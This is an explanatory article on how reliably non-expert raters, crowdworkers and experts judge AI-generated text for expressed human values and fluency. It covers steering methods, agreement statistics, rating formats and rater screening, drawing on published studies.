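# How reliable are non-experts at judging AI text against human values?

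## What human ratings of AI text are for

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to a person's request, or prompt. Some replies are easy to check, such as the answer to a sum or a piece of code that should run. Many other requests have no single correct answer. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) attributes this problem to open-ended tasks, since a chatbot can give several plausible replies to one message and a document can be summarized well in more than one way. Researchers therefore ask people to read the text and judge it. These people are called raters (or annotators, labelers or evaluators), and each text or pair of texts they judge is called an item.

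Advice is the clearest example of where human ratings are needed. No reference book can settle whether someone should take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, because the answer depends on what matters more to that person. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) looked for conflicts between values like this one in the opening requests of 10,000 real chatbot conversations. They found one in a quarter of the requests for personal advice. To learn which way a model's replies lean on such questions, a developer needs someone to read them.

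The people who rate AI text are often non-experts, which means only that they have no professional training in the quality they are judging. They may be students, volunteers, or crowdworkers, who do small tasks for pay through online platforms such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Cost is one reason to use non-experts. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), a study of the values, rights and duties that bear on everyday situations, researchers paid $842.40 for about 38,000 judgments, or roughly two cents each. A better reason is that ordinary people will read the AI's replies.

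Increasingly, though, researchers have another language model, an automatic judge, rate the text. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used such judges before 2023, and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human ratings fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the automatic judge against people. Human ratings are therefore now also needed to check automatic judges. Where they exist, a few hundred of them may be the only evidence that many thousands of automatic scores are meaningful.

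### The Schwartz values

Raters need a definition of a value before they can rate a text for it. Many studies use the scheme of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that guide people across situations and that each person ranks differently. His *Basic Human Values* lists ten. For example, security means safety, harmony and stability in society and in one's own life. Benevolence is care for the welfare of the people one deals with often. Power covers status, prestige and control over people or resources.

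Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with values that have similar motives next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Achievement conflicts with benevolence, for example, because someone bent on personal success will tend to have less time to help others. Schwartz (2022) adds that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times. A short piece of advice usually recommends one act, so it usually has to favor one value over the other.

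The circle of values has no natural borders. Schwartz called his own division of it arbitrary in 1992. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided it more finely, into 19 values, and tested these on 6,059 people in 10 countries. Power, for example, became three values: dominance over people, control of resources, and "face", the protection of one's public image. Some neighboring values are very close, such as tradition and conformity, which both involve putting outside expectations ahead of one's own wishes. Tradition means deferring to religious and cultural customs, while conformity means deferring to people such as parents and bosses. If a reply tells someone to keep up the family feast because Grandmother would be hurt otherwise, two careful readers could easily file it under different values.

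### Steering

Researchers often want to change which values a model's text expresses. Steering means changing the model's prompt, weights or internal activations so that the output shows a chosen property, though some authors use the word only for changes to activations. The prompt is the easiest place to start. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) included a comparison condition in which they told the model it had a high level of a value, defined the value, and then asked the question. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) found that a prompt alone can move replies toward chosen Schwartz values. Developers can also adjust the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, by training it further on pairs of replies, one that expresses the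 value and one that does not.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes to produce each word. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure for changing them in *From Weights to Activations*. The researcher picks a concept, runs the model on contrasting texts (for example, prompts about love and prompts about hate), and takes the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, v. While the model generates a reply, the researcher adds εv to the activations e at chosen layers, so that e becomes e + εv, where ε sets the strength of the change. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding εv.

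Steering has no effect if ε is too small and can make the writing worse if ε is too large. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that changing activations can damage fluency or reasoning, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, note that activation methods often do worse than a plain prompt. Steering studies therefore tend to ask raters about both the value and fluency, meaning whether the text reads as well-formed language.

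### One rating from start to finish

One of the prompts Jin and colleagues print is about whether to celebrate traditional holidays even if they displace more personal or modern celebrations. The target value is tradition. Without steering, the model listed pros and cons. With an older activation method, it praised the holidays as a link to one's heritage but twice spelled them "holays". With their own method, ConVA, it called traditional holidays a source of joy and connection and advised the reader to honor them.

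A rater reads each reply and judges whether it is in line with the intended value and whether the language is fluent. The first judgment concerns control success, which is whether a steered output shows the value that the researchers steered toward. A sensible rater might judge the reply with the misspellings to be in line with the value but not fluent.

Any one rater can misread a text, so researchers collect several ratings per item and combine them. They may use a majority vote or, for numerical ratings, the mean or median. Suppose two raters think the ConVA reply favors tradition and a third thinks it is merely warm about holidays. Under majority vote, the item gets a yes. If 80 of 100 items get a yes, the researchers report a control success rate of 80%. That rate doesn't show how often raters disagreed, because a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one produce the same label.

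In the last step, researchers give the automatic judge the same replies and a written version of the question, then check how often its answers match the pooled labels. If the match is good, they use it to score the many items no rater has seen.

Comparing human ratings with an automatic judge's can also expose a fault in the judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 52 people score the logical quality of replies from 1 to 5. On average, people gave unsteered replies 4.10 and the most heavily steered replies 3.88, while the automatic judge gave them 3.97 and 3.41. Both ranked the replies in the same order, but the judge's average fell about two and a half times as much. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge was marking down the replies' values as well as their reasoning. They would have had much less reason to suspect this without the human scores.

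### Three questions that sound alike

"Is this reply aligned with power?" looks like a simple question, but a rater can hear at least three in it.

- Does the text express power?
- Do I approve of the text?
- Does the text match my own values?

A hypothetical reply advises an ambitious friend to accept a promotion because they will run the department and nobody will be able to overrule them. A rater who hates giving orders could say that the reply clearly expresses power as a value and is sound advice for this friend, but has nothing to do with the rater's own priorities. A rater who cares a great deal about tradition might say that a preachy, badly argued reply in favor of old customs expresses tradition and matches their own priorities, but still disapprove of the reply.

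Only the first question measures value expression, which is how strongly a text reflects a given value, whether or not the rater shares it. The Schwartz scheme suits that question because it is descriptive and treats no value as good or bad in itself. Researchers who ask which of two replies a person prefers are measuring approval, a common design that works well for other purposes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh decided against using the third question as their main measure, though it is appealing when the aim is to fit a model to its user. A user who says that a reply reflects their values may be reacting to other qualities of the reply that changed along with the values it expresses.

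Raters may confuse the three even when the question is carefully worded. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked raters only which values a post expressed. They still found that for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

### Reliability and validity

Raters can agree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, and still mislabel a text. Suppose three raters are asked whether this reply expresses security: "Join the cybersecurity start-up. It may fold within a year, but no two days will be alike." They notice the word "security", think of passwords and locked doors, and answer yes, both on first reading and a week later. By Schwartz's definitions they are wrong, because the reply puts novelty and excitement, which he calls stimulation, ahead of stability.

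If raters all misunderstand "security" in the same way, their ratings of it can have high reliability but no validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same items agree, and validity is how far ratings capture the quality they are meant to capture. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error a problem of validity. Adding raters reduces the effect of random errors, such as slips of attention, because these tend to cancel out. It doesn't correct a shared misunderstanding, because raters who share it will give the same wrong label and make it look better supported.

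The misunderstanding is plausible. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, to write sentences that exemplify security, without further guidance, the results contained many words like "online", "digital" and "financial".

Chehbouni and colleagues apply the point to automatic judges. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but those ratings may not be valid themselves. A judge that matched the three raters in the example would get a perfect score on this test even though it repeated their mistake.

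### How far apart the published figures are

Validity is hard to measure without an answer key, but reliability is easier to measure, and many studies that ask people to judge values report it. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often they use each rating.

Agreement between raters varies widely across studies. The three raters in Jin and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.90 on control success. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators marked the values present in 240 model-generated texts and reached 0.81. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators picked the most prominent of ten Schwartz values in Russian texts, with two annotators per text, and the kappa was 0.58. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, three annotators judged whether a value, right or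 duty was relevant to a situation, and the kappa was 0.07. Epstein and colleagues instead measured the correlation between two people's rankings of the values in the same post, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average among their 1,079 raters was 0.20. Agreement can also be low for qualities other than values, as it was among the people who scored logical quality for Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who reached a kappa of 0.10.

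The annotators with the kappa of 0.07 gave the same answer 90% of the time, while those with the kappa of 0.58 agreed on only 62% of texts. Kappa reverses the order because it adjusts for how often annotators would agree by guessing. The second group had ten labels to choose from, so guessing would have produced about 10% agreement. For the first group, in *Value Kaleidoscope*, the figure was about 90%, which can only happen if nearly all the ratings were the same answer.

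That accounts for some of the spread, but probably not most of it. Jin and colleagues showed raters replies that had been steered toward a single value, while Epstein and colleagues used ordinary social media posts and argue that many of them have no single correct label. The raters also differed. Three people recruited at a university and briefed on the Schwartz scheme may come to share an interpretation of it that a thousand strangers do not. If so, their agreement would be weak evidence that the interpretation is right.

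## What raters are asked: value alignment, control success and fluency

Two studies can both report how well a model's replies align with a value such as security but ask different questions to measure it. To measure control success, Jin and colleagues had their automatic judge decide whether outputs "prioritize a specific value". Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people how strongly a reply emphasized a value, whether or not the reply prioritized it. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, asked how strongly a text "supports or opposes" a value.

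A rater can answer these questions differently for the same text. Suppose a model writes, "Forget job security. Nobody ever had an interesting life by clinging to a pension." A rater could reasonably give the text a high score for emphasis on security, since that is its main subject. But the text belongs near the bottom of a scale from opposition to support, and it clearly doesn't prioritize security.

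Some studies ask raters only whether something is present. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered models toward topics such as fishing and dog training, then asked people how much the topic showed up, telling them to "Ignore whether the concept belongs there." That instruction makes sense for topics, because the researchers deliberately pushed them into unrelated replies. It would work poorly for values, because a pasta recipe can mention safety without expressing the value of security.

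### Does fluent text have to make sense?

Published definitions of fluency disagree on whether a text has to be meaningful. Narrow definitions cover only grammar and flow. In some of the tests in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, an automatic judge rated "purely the well-formedness of the prose" and ignored what the text was about. Broad definitions also include meaning. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *DENEVIL*, asked raters whether a text was "well-formed and meaningful". The sentence "A pension is the Tuesday of every career, so water it quietly" passes the narrow test because it is grammatical and reads smoothly, but it fails the broad one because it doesn't mean anything.

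Raters in the steering study were told to judge "the quality of the English only", but also to mark down "sentences that don't make sense".

An advantage of the narrow test is that a rater who finds the advice foolish can't lower the fluency score for that reason. Text can also be well written but have poor content. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes an analysis of summaries in which language quality had almost no correlation with how much of the source's meaning a summary covered, although good coverage did require good language.

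But a study that uses the narrow test needs another question to catch nonsense, and the set of questions that several steering studies share can miss some of it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the fluency judge ignores relevance and "coherence with any broader context". The relevance judge considers only the topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". A reply that recommends the safe job in its first sentence and recommends quitting it in its third could get full marks from both.

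Researchers usually cap the length of the output, which cuts some replies off mid-sentence, so they also have to decide how raters should treat these replies. Duan and colleagues told raters to disregard the missing ending, and under the rubric in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), a cut-off ending is not a fluency defect. Without such a rule, a steering method that makes replies longer would lose points for fluency just because more of its replies hit the cap.

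### Why studies report control success and fluency together

Human raters also find that strong steering can damage the language. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings to text that researchers had steered toward emotions. With stronger steering, raters saw more of the intended emotion for five of the six emotions, but the text became less clear. Jin and colleagues noticed that fluency suffered most when they steered a model's last five layers. They guess that these layers arrange the output words, so steering them toward a value disrupts the wording.

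The damage also appeared in their human ratings. The three raters judged about 86% of the outputs of an older activation method fluent, against nearly 100% for a plain prompt, although the older method conveyed the target value more often. Reporting only control success would have made the older method look better than the prompt.

Reporting only fluency would be just as misleading, because perfect fluency can mean that the steering did nothing. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) confirms that steering tends to reduce fluency when it works. But in models trained to follow instructions, activation steering mostly failed, and the text was nearly indistinguishable from unsteered text.

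The trade-off between control and fluency can be avoided. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026), neuron-level editing had the highest control success rate on all ten Schwartz values and kept fluency above 97% on each. The older activation method and further training both lost fluency on several values.

Even together, the two rates don't show how many replies meet both criteria. If 80% of replies express the target value and 86% are fluent, the share that do both could be anywhere from 66% to 80%. The low end is quite possible, since the replies that steering changes most may also be the ones it makes less fluent.

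One solution is to combine the scores for each reply before averaging. The judge in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three qualities, including fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three scores a, b and c, which is 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or zero if any score is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A reply with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

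### One reply in six formats

The response format matters as well as the wording. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's new restaurant, and a model steered toward security replies:

> Keep your savings in the bank. A new restaurant can fold within a year, and you would lose the cushion cushion that lets you sleep at night. If you want to help your friend, offer to wait tables on Saturdays.

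**Yes/no.** The rater can answer yes to whether the reply is in line with security. To judge fluency, the rater has to decide whether one doubled word is enough for a no, and two careful raters could easily disagree. The format also doesn't show how strongly a reply aligns with a value. A reply that favored the restaurant but advised keeping three months' rent in the bank might get the same yes for security.

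In a **forced choice of one value**, raters must name the value that the reply expresses most. Here they would pick security, which ignores the last sentence's show of some benevolence. The format works when one value clearly dominates. When two are about equal, raters who understand the text the same way can still pick different labels, and the study will count that as disagreement. The annotators of Russian texts in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* had to choose one value.

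Raters can score a reply on a graded scale, such as 1 to 6, giving it perhaps 6 for security, 3 for benevolence and 1 for power. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used such a scale and asked about six values per reply: three that mattered in the scenario and three that a classifier had judged irrelevant. The irrelevant values help identify raters who see values that aren't there.

A weakness of scales is that people apply them differently, so the same reply can get a 4 from one person and a 5 from another. Scores can also bunch at one end. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, people rated fluency from 0 to 2 and gave 77% of replies the top score, which made good methods hard to tell apart.

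In pairwise comparison, raters choose between two texts, so they don't have to decide what a 4 means on a rating scale. For example, a rater asked which reply expresses security more strongly would pick one that recommends saving over one that says "Invest only what you can afford to lose". In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five raters each made 200 such comparisons, picking the text that expressed an emotion more strongly and the one that was more fluent.

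A comparison can't show how good the winner is, though. If neither reply has much to do with security, one still wins. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) make this objection to pairwise tests in general in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* The work of comparing every pair also grows quickly, because n texts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Eight texts make 28 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

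Ranking four texts settles six pairwise comparisons at once. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart first and second place were, and it forces raters to order texts they may find equally good. Like a pairwise choice, it also doesn't show whether the texts are good or bad overall.

**Marking errors.** Dou and colleagues had crowdworkers highlight the exact words that were wrong, choose one of ten error types, rate the severity from 1 to 3 and explain the problem. In the savings reply, a rater would highlight "cushion cushion" and then have to choose between the error type for extra words and the one for repetition.

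Only this format, of the six, shows where a text goes wrong. But it is expensive: Dou and colleagues paid each worker $40 to take a training course and test, then $3.50 per paragraph. It also suits fluency better than values, since the savings reply expresses security through its advice as a whole rather than any one phrase.

### An early ranking study, and a way to recover the level

*DENEVIL* is an example of what ranking leaves out. In 2023 Duan and colleagues wrote prompts that tempted language models to violate moral principles, such as not discriminating by nationality, and then tested ways of preventing such violations. Two college students compared three outputs for each of 200 prompts. One output came from ChatGPT without added instructions, and the other two came from ChatGPT with different added instructions. The students scored the three relative to one another, from 1 to 3, on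 fluency and on how badly each violated the principle.

The two raters agreed well, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.82. They also worked fast, each spending about two and a half hours, or about 15 seconds per text if both scored all 600.

The students' scores ranked the texts produced with VILMO, Duan and colleagues' own method, as the least objectionable. But a classifier that the researchers had trained still found violations in 58% of ChatGPT's outputs with VILMO, compared with 70% of its ordinary outputs. The students' ranking could show this improvement, but not that more than half of the outputs still broke the principle.

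Kim and colleagues get around this by ranking new texts against older ones that already have scores. To produce those scores, they had language models compare pairs of texts for a given value, over and over, and fitted a statistical model to the results. Each text gets a score θ. The chance that text 1 beats text 2 is then

e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂).

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time, and a text one point ahead wins 73% of the time. Kim and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from −10 (strong opposition to the value) to +10 (strong support). An automatic judge scores a new reply by placing it among the older texts.

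They used ranking because direct ratings by language models were unstable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to +10, they disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. Ranking reduced this to 29%.

Kim and colleagues then checked the scores against human judgment. Twenty-five evaluators gave 2,000 ratings on the same scale from −10 to +10, with the value and its definition on screen. One item, for which the right score isn't obvious, paired stimulation ("Excitement, novelty, and challenge in life") with a sentence from someone who secretly fantasizes about a coworker.

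The table compares the ranking-based scores with direct ratings by four language models. The last column shows the share of texts for which the ranking-based score was closer to the human rating than the model's rating was.

| Source of the score | Average distance from the human rating | Ranking-based score closer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking-based (*VALUEFLOW*) | 1.4 | – |
| Qwen3 | 2.1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 2.5 | 65.5% |
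| Phi-4 | 4.2 | 66.5% |
| Mistral-3.1 | 4.2 | 78.7% |

The evaluators made 1,500 more judgments in two other formats. When they chose which of two texts better expressed a value, the ranking-based scores matched their choice 85.3% of the time. Most mismatches involved texts with similar scores. The average gap between the two scores was 2.8 points for mismatches and 6.4 points for matches. When evaluators sorted texts into six ordered bands, the system's band matched theirs 60.8% of the time and was within one band 86.7% of the time.

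This is good evidence that automatic judges do better when they rank than when they rate. It is weaker evidence about how people should judge, because Kim and colleagues didn't test which format gets the best answers from human raters. They also report how far the system's judgments are from people's, but not how far people's are from each other's, so it's hard to say whether an average distance of 1.4 is as close as a second person would get.

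### Does the format change the result?

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tested rating formats on people. Twenty people judged eight answers to one question about a page on the researchers' organization's intranet ("Why are listening tests conducted?"). The answers came from four language models, one good and one bad from each, and were judged for honesty and comprehensibility. Five people used a five-point scale, five answered yes/no questions, five compared pairs, and five picked the best and worst of four texts at a time. The researchers also collected spoken and written comments, which they count as two further methods.

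GPT-4 came first in every format, but the order of the other models changed. Luminous-Base was second in the pairwise comparison, while LLaMA was second on the five-point scale and in the yes/no format. Mistral was last in all three. In the best-and-worst format, Mistral's score of −6 put it second, ahead of LLaMA on −15. (Popp and colleagues write that Mistral always came last, but that doesn't fit their own scores.)

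Some of this reshuffling is probably chance. A different group of five people rated each format, which Popp and colleagues acknowledge is too few for meaningful comparisons between models. The three lower-rated models also had very close averages of 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72 on the five-point scale. The format seems unlikely to reverse a large difference between models, but it could well change the order of models with similar scores.

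The formats differed more clearly in how much work they required. The five-point scale took 26 minutes on average and the pairwise comparison took 61. Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious, and some participants began to skim. In the yes/no group, two of five wanted an option such as "partly true". Popp and colleagues estimate that a properly sized comparison of eight texts would cost about €69 with the scale and €2,297 with pairs. These estimates are rough because they depend on data from five people per format, but the scale looks like the better default when a study has many texts.

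In interviews afterwards, 45% of participants said they had found it hard to tell whether a text was honest, partly because honesty depends on what the author intended. The definition they had to use instead said that honesty "encompasses correctness, context adherence, answer relevancy and completeness", so a sincere but incomplete answer would count as less honest.

### Definitions, blinding and order

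Raters do not always use the definitions they are shown. Popp and colleagues defined answer relevancy as how relevant "the context provided was to the user query". Taken literally, this refers to the intranet text, which was the same for all eight answers, so all eight should have received the same score. But their averages ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 on the five-point scale. The raters evidently judged the answers instead, based on the criterion's name or common sense. Participants also had trouble separating fluency from readability, even with definitions of both.

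Besides a definition, Duan and colleagues gave the two students an introduction, examples and a quiz on spotting violations, which the students repeated until they passed. Popp and colleagues had a supervisor in the room, and some participants couldn't have finished the task without asking questions. Online crowdworkers usually have nobody to ask. Having to scroll back and forth between the text and the questions frustrated all five people who used the five-point scale. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, warn that poor interface design can harm both validity and reliability.

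Blinded raters don't know which method produced a text. Duan and colleagues blinded their raters, and Dou and colleagues also hid whether a person or a machine had written each text. Blinding matters most when the raters have a stake in the result, as in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, where the five raters were the paper's own authors. But even blinded raters will soon recognize a steering method that keeps producing misspellings like "holays".

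The target value is harder to hide, because a question about control success has to name it. A rater who reads "Does this reply express security?" will look for security and may find it. Asking about irrelevant values as well, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did, makes the target less obvious. Researchers can also mix in unsteered replies to see how often raters say yes anyway.

The order of items can also affect the ratings. A mediocre reply may look good after three garbled ones, and raters get tired. Showing items in a random order for each rater spreads these effects across the methods. Popp and colleagues randomized the order of both texts and questions, but a technical error left the questions in a fixed order in the yes/no format.

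When raters answer several questions about one item, a fixed order can be better. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, raters first saw the reply alone and judged its fluency. The next screen added the user's request, and the last one named the topic the researchers had steered toward. Raters couldn't go back and change an answer, so knowing the topic couldn't influence the fluency score. No rater saw two replies to the same request.

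The paper prints the wording of all three screens, so readers can check what "fluent" meant. Such documentation has been far from standard. Popp and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Howcroft and colleagues, *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, whose subtitle calls for evaluation sheets and standardized definitions. Two years later, Gehrmann and colleagues wrote that human evaluations vary a lot and rarely produce replicable results, because researchers don't document them well enough. Popp and colleagues used non-standard definitions themselves, and learned only after the study that others were already working on standard ones.

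## Choosing and screening raters: volunteers, crowdworkers and experts

Researchers can rate the text themselves, ask students, pay crowdworkers, train a small group, or hire people who work in the relevant field. These raters differ in cost, in how much they know about the quality they are judging, and in how independent they are of the researchers. Researchers who do their own rating add no cost and know the definitions best, but they have the most to gain from a good result.

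Some researchers rate the texts themselves. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a model's writing sound less like AI by removing one direction from its activations. To check whether this made the text worse, they had an automatic judge compare the fluency and relevance of three versions: the model's normal output, the altered output, and output from the same model before it was trained to be an assistant. The only human check on the judge came from one of the paper's authors, who rated 60 pairs of texts with the labels hidden. This author's overall preference matched the judge's in all six comparisons, which covered each pairing of the three versions on both fluency and relevance.

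However, the judge scored the altered text 0.74 points lower for relevance than the normal text on a five-point scale, while the author's scores showed no difference on average. With only one rater, we can't tell why the author and the judge differed. It could be chance, since there were only 20 pairs of each kind, or the author may have recognized the altered text, which tends to be more direct and less formatted, and favored it unintentionally.

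Students are more independent than authors, although they may know the researchers or want to please them. Researchers can brief them in person and watch them work. Jin et al. and Duan et al. both used raters from universities.

Unpaid volunteers are harder to find. In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) tried to attract them with a game. Players see a passage one sentence at a time and guess where a machine took over from a human writer. An exact guess earns five points, a late guess earns fewer, and a leaderboard ranks the players. For the pilot, though, the researchers paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers to do ten rounds each, and only 7.9% kept playing afterwards.

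Crowdworkers are cheaper than experts, but not always by much. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer paid crowdworkers $0.20 to rate a paragraph-length story. For *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), English teachers from the freelancing site Upwork rated 200 stories in at most five hours, for at least $28 an hour, or about $0.70 per story. At these rates, three ratings for each of 200 stories would cost $120 with crowdworkers and $420 with teachers, before platform fees. A research group could probably afford the extra $300, but with 20,000 stories the difference would be $30,000.

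Experts are also harder to identify for values than for grammar, where an English teacher is a reasonable choice. A psychologist who works with the Schwartz scheme knows its definitions but isn't necessarily a better judge of how ordinary readers will take a piece of advice.

### Can several crowdworkers replace one expert?

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues made much of the early case for crowdworkers in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They bought 21,690 labels on Mechanical Turk for $25.82, collecting ten per item on five language tasks that already had expert labels. In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and scored each from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

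An expert's emotion scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.42 for a single crowdworker's. Averaging the scores of four crowdworkers did about as well as using one expert. The number of crowdworkers needed varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust or sadness, while surprise took nine, and even ten were not enough for fear.

In another task, workers decided whether the word "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, the head of a foreign country or the president of the United States. Their majority vote differed from the expert label in one of 177 cases. The workers were right in that case, because the expert label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

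These tasks suited averaging because the items were short and most of the questions had definite answers. The headline task is the closest to judging values, but nearly everyone already has a working idea of anger, while fewer people have one of "conformity" as Schwartz defines it.

In a later study of summaries, averaging crowdworkers' scores did not bring them into line with experts' scores. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had five crowdworkers and three experts rate each of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. The experts had all written about summarization, two for academic conferences and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups got the same instructions and scored four qualities from 1 to 5: coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency and relevance. When the researchers averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between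 the two groups' averages was close to zero.

One of the summaries, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency, because it got the facts right. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Another summary of the same story was clean and accurate, and the experts gave it 5.0 on all four qualities. The crowdworkers' averages for it were between 3.4 and 3.8. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers formed an overall impression of each summary and let it influence all four scores.

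Carelessness alone can't explain this result. The crowdworkers reached an alpha of 0.49 among themselves, compared with 0.41 for the experts in their first round, and people who click at random don't agree that well. The workers were apparently measuring something different from the experts, so adding more workers would only have made that measurement more precise.

The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked scores that were far from their colleagues' and could see what those colleagues had given. Some of that rise must come from corrected mistakes, but some may come from experts moving toward the group.

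Karpinska and colleagues found a similar problem with stories. They collected ratings of 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a weak language model by today's standards. English teachers gave the two kinds different ratings. Crowdworkers who saw only one kind gave both similar average scores, but when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, they rated the human one higher. This is another reason to include some unsteered replies in a steering study.

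Crowdworkers' ratings also changed from day to day. When Karpinska and colleagues repeated a task on a second day with the same stories and new workers, alpha for grammar fell from 0.21 to −0.03, slightly below chance. On a third day it rose to 0.18. A team that had collected ratings only on the second day could not have known that agreement was unusually low.

Teachers weren't a perfect standard either. They took longer to rate GPT-2's stories than human ones, and agreed with each other less about GPT-2's. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, three teachers rated a random mix of human and GPT-2 stories and clearly preferred the human ones on every quality except grammar, where only two of the three scored the human stories higher.

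Both kinds of result can be true, because whether crowdworkers are suitable depends on which quality of a text they judge. Gehrmann and colleagues cite work that recommends experts for judging whether a text is useful or repeats itself, and finds crowdworkers suitable for other qualities if researchers interpret the ratings with care. They also cite evidence that crowdworkers judge a text more by its form than by its content. This is a concern when they rate value expression, which depends mostly on content.

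### The five frequent chatbot users

By 2021, untrained people struggled even to tell machine text from human text. Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked untrained evaluators whether a person or GPT-3 had written a text, and why. Evaluators sometimes cited the same feature of a text as evidence for opposite conclusions.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found people who were very good at detecting AI text. The study started with five freelancers from Upwork, who each read 60 nonfiction articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o. Four of the five never used chatbots or used them only for things other than writing. These four flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. They still rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

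The fifth rater edited AI text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. The majority vote of these five raters was wrong on one of 300 articles, which included some from other models and some that the researchers had disguised. The five raters received no training from the researchers and no feedback on their answers.

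The frequent users' written explanations show that they had learned from experience which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The inexperienced readers also thought correct grammar pointed to a human author, but the frequent users knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots do.

Relevant experience seems to have mattered more here than credentials. All the participants were freelancers who described themselves as native English speakers, and the two groups differed in how they used chatbots. But people who edit or write for a living may be better readers in general, and nine people are too few to show how much of the difference comes from chatbot use.

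The raters' experience was also narrow. One of the five relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, another company's chatbot. On articles by Claude, this person missed 20% of the AI texts and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. A second person, who had done well on GPT-4o, caught only 17% of the articles by a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro, and none of the disguised ones. The majority vote hid both failures because the other raters made up for them.

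Detecting AI text is a different task from judging values. Someone either did or didn't use a model to write an article, so Russell and colleagues could check their raters' answers and identify the accurate raters. There is usually no correct answer on record for which value a reply expresses. Knowing that chatbots overuse "testament" also doesn't help a rater decide whether a reply favors security. The equivalent experience for judging values would probably be practice in applying Schwartz's definitions to texts, including difficult ones.

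### Screening, step by step

Most researchers can't pick raters by their track record, so they screen candidates instead. On a crowdwork platform, they usually filter first by country, number of past tasks and approval rate (the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted). *Style Over Substance* (2023) admitted only workers in the United States with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%.

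Filters based on approval rate exclude fewer people than they seem to. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more, because most clients are reluctant to reject even poor work. Country matters more, as workers from countries where English isn't the main language gave human-written stories lower scores for coherence and relevance than equally qualified workers from English-speaking countries did. But some workers get around the country filter with software that hides their location.

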